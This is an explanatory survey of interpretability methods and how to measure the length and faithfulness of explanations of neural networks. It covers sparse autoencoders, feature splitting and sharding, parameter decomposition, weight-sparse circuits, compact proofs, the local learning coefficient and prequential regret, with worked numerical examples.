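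| Grouping inputs or activations into clusters | Compresses the inputs and makes testable predictions | Gives no causal account and may fail on unusual inputs |
| Sparse autoencoders | Balance accuracy and simplicity | May include features that hardly affect the output |
| Circuits | Give causal accounts that interventions can test | Treat each circuit separately and appeal to few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly | Have no known way to give useful results for much larger models |

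Ayonrinde and Jaburi used a written rubric to judge methods of explaining networks, and they rated compact proofs highest. In this method, researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher limit or a proof that takes less computation to check. The comparison is uneven because compact proofs evaluate explanations that other methods have produced.

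### The choice of language

The number of bits depends on the language, so someone could make a favourite explanation look short by inventing a symbol for it. Fixing the language in advance or counting the definition of every new symbol prevents this. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between them. If translation in either direction takes 5,000 bits, the switch can change the difference between two shortest programs by at most 10,000 bits. The long explanation in the example would still be ahead by at least 26,000 bits if the error stayed the same.

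This reply does not help when explanations have similar lengths. Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit, and report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. A new language could easily reverse a difference of one unit.

A researcher also has to decide what the explanation should describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that researchers use sparse autoencoders to find short descriptions of activations, and a method called VPD to find short descriptions of the parameters that matter for each input. Neither is necessarily a short description of the computation, which is what researchers ultimately want to understand. The paper describes finding a general measure of computational simplicity as an open problem.

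### Short for a computer, obscure to a person

The shortest program that reproduces a network's behaviour might be dense code with no recognizable steps, just as a compressed file is shorter than the text it contains but nobody can read it. Compact proofs have a version of this problem, because an explanation counts as simple if its proof takes little compute to check.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the conciseness of an explanation by its length relative to a background theory, so concepts that the reader already has add little length. "The network adds angles on a circle" is short for someone who knows trigonometry, but much longer for someone who first needs to learn what an angle is. A short explanation by this measure is more likely to be clear. But two readers may rank the same explanations differently, so choosing a language for the explanation also means deciding which readers it is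 for.

The objection applies only to the claim that short explanations are easier to use. Even if a 20-bit explanation is obscure, it is very unlikely to predict the results of 100 ablations by luck.

### What a short account leaves out

If a network relies on some detail only in unfamiliar cases, an explanation that omits the detail will look faithful until the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using two-layer transformers that learned to close brackets. After "([", for example, the network must close the square bracket before the round one. The training sequences contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

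To choose a closing bracket, the network's second attention layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the activations that determine where this layer attends, keeping only the directions along which these activations varied most in 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from the training data. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. Even with eight directions, it failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The directions with the most variation seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are often enough for familiar sequences.

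A different simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers forced the layer to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so anyone who relied on it would overestimate the network's performance there.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows more simply how a short account can lose something important. With only the two directions along which its activations varied most, a network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until it had at least four. The amount of variation along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's answers depend on it.

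Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions matched the original networks less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but more deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap. The largest differences occurred when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

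A defender of short explanations can reply that the four-direction account was never equally faithful, and that an explanation's length should include corrections for its errors on every input it claims to cover. If the sender also has to transmit the network's answers for new arrangements of brackets, she must list many exceptions, and the account with its exceptions is no longer short. This reply keeps the third premise but narrows it, because two explanations are now equally faithful only over a stated range of inputs. Researchers may not have examples from the whole range in advance. Friedman and colleagues think that including unfamiliar inputs when fitting a simplification would help in some cases, but that the simplification could still drop features that the network represents weakly and needs to generalize.

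## Measuring the length of an explanation

The length of an explanation depends on whether it describes a network's activations, the parameters that matter for a given input, or the computation that turns the input into an answer. For the toy adder, these descriptions are almost the same, because one activation holds the sum, three weights produce it, and the computation is one addition. In a language model, someone could list every active feature without knowing which weights produced it, and could list those weights without understanding what they compute together.

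### The cost of sending activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a code for activations. Suppose its dictionary has 16,384 entries, of which 50 are active on a given input. For each active entry, the sender needs log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits to identify it and, say, 8 bits to state how strongly it is active. The message takes 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the general form as an upper bound,

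description length ≤ L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active entries, B the number of bits for each strength and D the size of the dictionary. The true cost can be lower because the order of the entries doesn't matter. Picking out an unordered set of 50 entries takes about 486 bits instead of 700, and shorter names for common entries would save more.

A public SAE for one layer of GPT-2 has 65 active entries out of 25,000 for each token. Sending which entries are active and their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations.

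Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one entry is active for each sequence, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits. With 7 bits for its strength, the formula gives 2,006 bits. The paper prints 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them. With the corrected total, the SAE still has the shorter code, but by a much smaller margin.

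A more realistic way to cheat is to store one dictionary entry for each activation vector in the dataset. With a million entries, the sender needs only 20 bits to identify one, far fewer than 1,100, but the receiver needs the dictionary too. A dictionary of D entries, each with d numbers of B bits, takes up D × d × B bits. The table divides this size across a million activation vectors, with d = 768 and B = 8.

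| Code | Message, bits per vector | Dictionary, bits per vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 6,144 | 0 | 6,144 |
| SAE with 50 of 16,384 entries active | 1,100 | 101 | 1,201 |
| One entry for each vector | 20 | 6,144 | 6,164 |

The memorizing dictionary is a copy of the data with an index added. The SAE's dictionary takes about 101 million bits, and its shorter messages save that many bits after roughly 20,000 vectors (ignoring reconstruction errors). Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the dictionary's size becomes negligible as the dataset grows. That is true of a fixed-size dictionary, but a memorizing dictionary grows with the data.

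### Dots, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths until each reproduced unseen images with about the same error, and rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, which hardly changed that error. They then calculated the entropy of each entry's activations, the average number of bits that an ideal code would need, and judged the SAE with the smallest total to be the best.

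Narrow SAEs with many active entries learned dots and small fragments, and most of their description length came from specifying the strength of each active entry. Very wide SAEs with few active entries learned shapes close to whole digits, and needed more bits to identify which entries were active. The shortest descriptions came from an SAE between these extremes, whose entries looked like pen strokes that could be reused across several digits.

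The result is suggestive, but the SAEs described images rather than the inside of a network. The researchers also judged the strokes by eye, and their calculation left out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At 5 bits per number, a dictionary of 1,000 entries for images of 784 pixels would take 3.9 million bits, or 65 bits for each of the 60,000 training images. Counting these bits would favour narrower SAEs.

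A short code isn't necessarily readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement called independent additivity. The explanation of several active entries together must be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

An entry's meaning should not depend on which other entries are active. For example, "the first number is 3" should mean the same whether or not "the sum is 7" is also active. Otherwise a reader would have to learn how entries interact, and 16,384 entries form about 134 million pairs. An ordinary SAE meets this requirement because each active entry adds its own fixed direction to the reconstruction. A decoder in which entries modify one another might compress better, but it would violate this requirement.

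### When fewer active entries cost more bits

Researchers usually train SAEs to keep few entries active, which is not quite the same as making the description short. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one entry for each feature and activate both when both features are present. Or it could have three entries, for A alone, B alone and the two together, so that at most one is active at a time. The table gives the average number of active entries and the entropy for each choice, calculated with the formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues.

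| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Active entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (usually together) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs (usually together) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries, but it saves bits only when the features often occur together. In that case, a separate entry for the combination is arguably justified.

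Sparsity and description length can also favour different solutions when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. To keep few entries active, an SAE would use one entry for birds and another for all other animals, which takes 1.62 bits per input. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 1.50 bits. But this raises the average number of active entries from 0.50 to 0.75, so training for sparsity alone would never favour it.

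These examples are small-scale versions of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. An extreme case is an SAE with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. If splitting never stopped, the length of an explanation would depend mainly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it does stop. Their theory assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, with only a few active on any input. If so, a small SAE should recover the most common atomic features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. They illustrate the drawback of combined entries with an invented word, "sidewalktree". The word is useful to anyone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk, but describing a tree elsewhere then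 takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE they tested. In hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. They also found that SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. The theory requires a suitable level of sparsity, so a badly chosen setting could still cause splitting. Features that reappear in many dictionaries may reflect regularities in the text, so their stability alone does not prove that the model computes with them.

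### Sharding

Stable features can still have duplicates. Several entries can write almost the same direction but be active in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang (2026) call feature sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. For example, an SAE might have one entry for colour in sentences about clothes and another for colour in sentences about cars. Only one is active at a time, so sharding doesn't increase the number of active entries.

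Splitting a feature into two shards increases the description length. If colour occurs in 10% of inputs, a single yes-or-no entry for it takes 0.469 bits per input. Two shards that each cover half of those inputs together take 0.573 bits. Over a million inputs, that adds about 104,000 bits, plus 6,144 bits for the duplicate direction if each direction has 768 numbers of 8 bits. A researcher therefore has a reason to merge the shards when counting bits, but not when counting active entries.

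Zhang and Wang measured the dominance of each entry in more than 600 SAEs, meaning its average share of the total activation on an input. They counted two entries as redundant if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.7 (identical directions score 1). In the median SAE, entries in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active entry. Duplication is therefore more common among the entries that matter most when someone uses the SAE to explain a network.

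Dominant entries were also slightly harder to explain. Given an explanation of an entry, a language model had to rank three texts by how strongly they activated that entry. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% for the rest (guessing would give 17%). The difference was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE.

In one SAE trained on Pythia-160M, an entry that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose" had similar output directions (0.74) but were rarely active together. In a set of test prompts, adding either direction to the model's activations usually raised the logit of the same target word by a similar amount. This is good evidence that this pair is sharded, but redundancy takes other forms too. Only 21.5% of the pairs with similar output directions were active in largely separate places. In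 another 15.3%, one entry was active mostly where the other was.

Sharding looks like the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe, but it may exist only in the SAE. The network might have a single mechanism for colour that the SAE has divided by context. Researchers have to examine the network's weights to find out whether it has duplicate parts.

### Cutting up the weights

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divides the weights into parts instead of learning a dictionary for the activations. A network stores the connections between two layers as a matrix W, and VPD writes each matrix as

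W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent, a simple matrix that measures how much of the direction v is present in the incoming activations and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to the output. The adder's incoming weights already have this form, since they add the two inputs and pass the sum to the middle unit. The remainder Δ contains whatever the subcomponents miss. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can find more mechanisms than the layer has units.

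Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so the researchers look for one with four properties:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Few parts matter for any one input.
- The output stays nearly the same whichever combination of the other parts someone removes.
- Each part contains as little computational machinery as possible.

A second network estimates the causal importance g of each subcomponent for each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, VPD multiplies the subcomponent by

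m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A necessary subcomponent keeps its full strength whatever r is, while a removable one can take any strength. Training rewards decompositions in which the output barely changes. It chooses some values of r at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible, which is called adversarial ablation.

The adder shows why it isn't enough to remove all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once. Suppose someone describes its outgoing weight of 1 as the sum of ten parts of strength 1, each supposedly needed for only one value of the first number, and a remainder of −9. With only the relevant part switched on, 3 + 4 still gives 7. But if an adversary also switches on one of the "unnecessary" parts, the answer becomes 14, which shows that the ten special cases were never in the network.

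One subcomponent might still do two unrelated jobs. A penalty on the number of necessary parts would not separate them, because each input would need one part either way. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty, which for a part needed at n positions in the text is roughly n × log₂(1 + n). The penalty for a part needed at 1,000 positions is 9,967, whereas two parts needed at 500 positions each have a combined penalty of 8,969, so separating the jobs lowers the total. The researchers justify the logarithm by arguing that an error in a frequently used part does damage in more places, so its numbers need greater precision and therefore more bits. They also say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

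Subcomponents in different matrices can belong to one mechanism, so the researchers can also group them. Each time a group is needed, its cost is

log₂ k + α × (number of subcomponents in the group),

where k is the number of groups. Merging parts that usually occur together saves the bits for naming them separately. Merging parts that seldom do forces the reader to inspect machinery that is irrelevant to the input. The result depends on α, which the researchers did not tune carefully. They found most subcomponents interpretable on their own and rarely used the groups.

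### A decomposed language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and each token required 205 of them on average.

The original model's loss on held-out text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents active, but 2.94 with only those that had an importance above zero on each token. The short description therefore reproduces a considerably weaker model, with about the loss that the original had reached after 12% of its training compute.

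The decomposition also withstood only limited attacks. The researchers measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination and 40.2 when it had 320. They don't think perfect resistance is desirable, because inactive circuits each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise points in one direction. But they don't have a satisfactory answer to how much resistance is enough.

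The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wide layer of sparsely active features, much like the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given number of active parts, counted in any of three ways, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way to imitate each layer. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the model's final predictions, as they had trained VPD. The table gives the increase in loss for this fairer comparison, with all four MLPs replaced. Each replacement can receive either the original model's activations or the slightly wrong ones that earlier replacements produce.

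| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders have the lowest loss under the conditions they were trained for, but do very badly under the others. They seem to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does. VPD never has the lowest loss by a clear margin on any test, but its loss varies little between tests, as one would expect of parts that come from the original weights.

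VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly all their available features. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had several matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

However, different training runs of VPD agree less well than runs of per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. The average similarity between each direction and its closest match in another run was about 0.5 for VPD and 0.81 for the transcoders. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. If so, the length of a decomposition could still be informative even though its parts are not unique.

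One example shows how much the length of an explanation depends on the test it has to pass. Given the text "< u, v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. The researchers found 14 subcomponents that gave this prediction when all the others were off, but the prediction failed completely under adversarial ablation. For the shorter text "< u", the set they selected under adversarial ablation had 162 subcomponents. Removing two of the 14 from the original model cut the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, so the small set did matter to the prediction, but it left out most of what the model relied on.

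The researchers also used the decomposition to edit the model, which bears on the claim that better structure makes repair easier. They changed the output direction of one subcomponent to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but other text more. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it, so it is a favourable case for editing.

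The researchers call their measure "merely a proxy" for the length of the computation. A subcomponent with a short description can still interact with others in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the next layer's units. Even with the frequency penalty, some subcomponents seemed to do one job when their input was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. The researchers also draw attribution graphs of the subcomponents, but nobody can calculate the model's answer from such a graph without running the model.

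### Short computations

One way to get a short explanation of a computation is to train a network with few connections. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, then used the size of the remaining circuit to measure how interpretable the network was.

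Sparsity can shorten the description of a circuit, as a rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows. If a circuit has 30 connections chosen from ten million nonzero weights, identifying each connection takes 23.3 bits and recording its strength takes, say, 8 more, for a total of about 940 bits. In a dense network, the incoming weights of a single unit with 768 inputs take 6,144 bits at the same 8 bits each. Unlike a list of active features, a list of connections and their strengths is enough to run the circuit.

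Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made circuits easier to understand but the network less capable, and that larger networks offered a better compromise. Sparse circuits are also harder to apply to an existing dense model, which may do the same task differently. A short circuit in a sparse network shows that a short solution exists but, like the evolved skull network, does not show how an ordinary network works.

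Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated compact proofs highest among the methods they compared. The method, introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), trades the length of a proof against the accuracy it guarantees. The most obvious proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network, and it soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

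Suppose a trained adder receives two numbers from 0 to 999 and returns 1.0004a + 0.9997b, rounded to the nearest whole number. The answer is right if the error before rounding, 0.0004a − 0.0003b, is smaller than 0.5 in size. Three proofs are possible:

| Proof | Work required | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every pair | 1,000,000 runs | 100% |
| Assume that the two errors always add up | A few calculations | About 83% |
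| Use the fact that the two errors have opposite signs | A few calculations | 100% |

When the errors have opposite signs, their combined size can't exceed the larger of the two, which is at most 0.0004 × 999, or 0.3996. The proof that ignores the signs is just as short, but it only bounds the total error at 0.7, so it doesn't cover the largest pairs. Using the signs, which are one more fact about the mechanism, raises the guarantee with no noticeable extra work.

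Proof length can also distinguish networks that give identical answers. A proof about the adder needs to cover only its few weights, while a proof about the table has to cover every stored answer, unless the researcher can show that the answers follow a pattern. But in large networks, small uncertainties in one layer can grow in the next, and a proof that allows for the worst case at each step may guarantee very little. A weak bound could therefore mean that the network is disorderly, that the researcher has not understood it, or that the proof technique is too crude.

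None of these measures covers activations, parameters and computation at once, and someone could get a good score on any of them without having a good explanation.

| Measure | What it counts | What it omits | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active SAE entries | Entries needed for each input | The size of the dictionary and duplicates within it | Widen the dictionary until each entry memorizes a case |
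| SAE description length | Bits for the active entries and, if included, the dictionary | How the network produces and uses the activations | Leave out the dictionary or allow a larger error |
| Parameter decomposition | Subcomponents needed for each token, with a surcharge for frequent use | How the subcomponents interact | Use a weak adversary or fit two jobs into one subcomponent |
| Weight-sparse circuits | Units and connections needed for a task | How an ordinary dense network does the task | Choose a very narrow task or make one connection carry several meanings |
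| Compact proofs | Work needed to guarantee a level of accuracy | Inputs outside the stated range, and whether a person can follow the proof | Accept a loose bound or choose an easy range of inputs |

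## Measuring the complexity of the network itself

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decompositions give a description length only after someone has divided the network into parts, and a different division can give a different length. Measuring compressibility doesn't require dividing the network. A researcher stores the weights less and less precisely until the loss rises by a set amount. If the network still works with imprecise weights, their exact values held little information.

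In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed language models in several ways. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. A grid of 16 values takes 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16 or 32. The smallest grid that keeps the loss within the limit measures how compressible the model is. Factorization replaces a matrix of weights with a product of thinner matrices. For example, keeping the 100 strongest directions of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix reduces a million numbers to 200,100.

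The result depends on the compression method. Quantization, for example, rounds each weight separately, so it can't use the pattern in the toy table's stored answers. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare these practical limits with a quantity that doesn't depend on the method.

### Volume and the local learning coefficient

Suppose a network has one weight w, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is lowest at w = 0. If the excess loss is w², w must be between −0.001 and 0.001 to keep the excess below one millionth. If the excess loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere between about −0.032 and 0.032, because the curve is flatter near 0.

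The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes how fast this acceptable region shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller. Near a trained network, the volume of the region is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is 1 in both examples. For w², the region has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, it has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

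A smaller region takes more bits to specify. With a million samples, a sensible tolerance is an excess loss of one millionth per sample, which adds up to only about 1.4 bits over the whole dataset. Greater precision would take more bits to specify than it would save.

| Excess loss | Acceptable values of w | Share of the full range | λ | Bits to specify w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.1% | 1/2 | 10.0 |
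| w⁴ | −0.032 to 0.032 | 3.2% | 1/4 | 5.0 |

The complexity in these examples is λ × log₂ n bits for n samples. With a billion samples, that is about 15 bits for w² and 7.5 bits for w⁴.

If each of a network's d weights behaved like the w in w², λ would be d/2, and the LLC would give no more information than a parameter count. In neural networks, λ is usually lower because many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the right output is always 0. Its excess loss is w₁²w₂², which is small if either weight is close to 0. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2, and specifying both weights precisely enough to keep the excess loss below a millionth takes about 7 bits, compared with about 20 if the excess loss were w₁² + w₂².

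Duplication raises the LLC when the copies serve different contexts, but can leave it unchanged when one copy is redundant. Suppose a network adds numbers in three formats, and each adder has one adjustable weight, which should be 1. With a shared adder, λ is 1/2, which amounts to about 10 bits at a million samples. With a separate adder for each format, all three weights have to be right, so λ is 3/2, or about 30 bits. Now suppose that two adders receive the same inputs and the network sums their outputs. Their weights only have to add up to 1, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other, and λ is still 1/2.

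### The coefficient as a code length

Urdshals and colleagues prove that the LLC gives the cost of a two-part code for data. They measure redundancy, the extra length of the message compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data. For n samples, their theorem states that a two-part code exists with redundancy

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows.

In this formula, λ and m belong to the true distribution. The theorem has several assumptions:

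- The samples are independent and come from the same source.
- Some setting of the weights reproduces that source exactly.
- There are finitely many possible outcomes, and every setting of the weights gives each of them at least some fixed minimum probability.
- The weights lie in a bounded region, and the loss is a smooth (more precisely, analytic) function of them.

The proof constructs the code as follows:

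1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can produce lies within ε of an entry.
2. They give each entry a code of length log(total volume of weights / volume of weights within ε of the entry). An entry that many settings of the weights approximate therefore gets a short code.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the code for the nearest entry, and then sends the data encoded with that entry.
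4. They make ε proportional to 1/n. The encoded data then takes only a bounded amount more than it would under the true distribution. A much finer list would lengthen the first part of the message without a worthwhile saving in the second, while a much coarser list would do the reverse.
5. As n grows, the chosen entry approaches the true distribution, so the volume formula applies to it. Substituting 1/n for ε gives the length in the theorem.

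The list and its codes depend on volumes that nobody can calculate for a large network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical compressor. Language also violates the proof's assumption that samples are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe theoretical weakness. They suggest treating each chunk of training text as one independent sample. Even then, they say, the theory doesn't account for abilities that models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also doesn't address out-of-distribution inputs, because all the samples come from one source.

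The same reasoning suggests when a more complex solution is preferable. For a solution with average loss L, the total length is about nL + λ log n. If a simpler solution has a λ lower by 100 but a loss higher by 0.01 per sample, its total length is shorter up to about 117,000 samples, after which the more complex solution has the shorter total. This trade-off can make the best solution change suddenly, although the theory behind it concerns idealized Bayesian learning, not SGD.

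### Compressing the Pythia models

To connect the LLC with quantization, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. The cells of the rounding grid should be no larger than the region of acceptable weights, which implies that a network with d weights needs about

(λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. This treats volume as a stand-in for shape, which can mislead. If the loss depends on one weight as w² and ignores a second, the formula gives about 5 bits for each at a tolerance of one millionth. In fact, the first weight needs about 10 bits and the second needs none, and a uniform grid would have to use 10 for both.

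The researchers tested the relation on the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, because the curves bend at about that point. This rise lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 39%. Smaller and larger tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

Over a large part of training, the critical number of grid values rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits had R² values of 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect fit, but they excluded the checkpoints that did not follow the line. The formula, however, predicts a linear relation between the LLC and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values. These two relations are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, so the fits support a close relation but do not confirm its exact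 form.

Other compression methods gave less regular results:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantization with the best range for the grid | Nearly linear over selected checkpoints |
| Quantization with a range set by the largest weight | Rises with the LLC, but less linearly |
| Factorization | Compressibility mostly falls as the LLC rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
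| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Random noise of the same size for all weights | No simple pattern, probably because the weights change in size during training |
| Removing attention heads | Too irregular for a comparison |

Training time complicates all of these comparisons. In most of the models, the estimated LLC rises smoothly during training, and the critical number of grid values follows a similar curve. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training would also correlate with the LLC. A stronger test would compare networks with the same training time and loss but different LLCs.

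The experiments also did not cover unfamiliar inputs, because the researchers estimated the LLC on the Pile, the text collection used to train the models. They suggest that a measure that can distinguish memorization from a general solution would help predict out-of-distribution behaviour, but they did not test such a prediction.

### Estimating the coefficient in a large model

Nobody can measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly. Researchers instead let the weights wander at random near their trained values, with a bias towards low loss and a pull back to the starting point. The estimate is

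λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where nβ sets the strength of the bias towards low loss. The toy losses show why this works. With nβ = 30 and no pull, the average excess loss is 1/60 for w² and 1/120 for w⁴. Multiplying by 30 gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values.

The pull can distort the estimate. For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 300. With the same settings, the estimates for the toy losses would be about 0.08 and 0.001. These figures don't apply to Pythia, because real networks have different curvature and their procedure also adapts its step sizes, but they show that the settings can affect the estimate more than the loss does.

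The LLC estimates for Pythia are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights, and the researchers describe them as unrealistic. Taken literally, an LLC in the hundreds would mean that the largest model needed less than a millionth of a bit per weight, although any real grid needs at least one bit. The value of β recommended by theory makes the estimates unstable, and the mathematical guarantees for the random walk require conditions that don't hold for all neural networks. The method can be accurate for deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the true values.

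For these reasons, Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only between checkpoints of the same model, using the same settings. They regard the agreement with quantization as an independent check on the estimates. This agreement is evidence that the estimates move in the right direction, but not that their size is right.

### The cost of learning the labels

Prequential regret measures complexity during training instead of in the finished weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes it with a sender and a receiver who both have the same pictures, untrained network and exact training recipe. Only the sender has the labels. She sends the first block of labels with a code that treats every class as equally likely. Both then train the network on that block, use its predictions to set the code for the next block, and so on. At the end, the receiver has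 all the labels and can reproduce the trained network without being sent any weights.

The regret is

R = (bits used to send the labels in this way) − (bits needed to send them with the final network).

Suppose there are 1,000 pictures in ten classes, so that sending a label takes 3.3 bits when the network can't predict it. If the labels follow a rule that the network learns perfectly from the first 100 pictures, the message takes about 332 bits. If the labels are random, earlier ones never help with later ones, and the message takes about 3,322 bits even if the network eventually memorizes them all. The final network predicts the labels perfectly in both cases, so the regret is 332 bits for the rule and 3,322 for memorization.

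Yang and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained weights. This length is measured with a code that gives short descriptions to weights that the training procedure often produces. The condition is that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could give them knowing only the pictures, the training procedure and the final weights. The condition can fail if the network fits the training data badly, or if it memorizes the labels so thoroughly that the weights almost identify them. Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network.

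They also derive a limit on the number of test errors, but for deterministic training it doesn't rule out any number of errors. The limit excludes only outcomes whose probability is below δ/2 divided by the number of ways to split the data into training and test sets, where δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. Every split has a higher probability than that, so even a network that got every test example wrong would satisfy the limit. The evidence for regret as a predictor therefore comes from the experiments.

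Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They varied the depth, batch size, weight decay, random seed and subset. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's performance on training and test images. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and this gap was 0.92, whether they measured performance by loss or by accuracy. An earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had correlations of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for accuracy.

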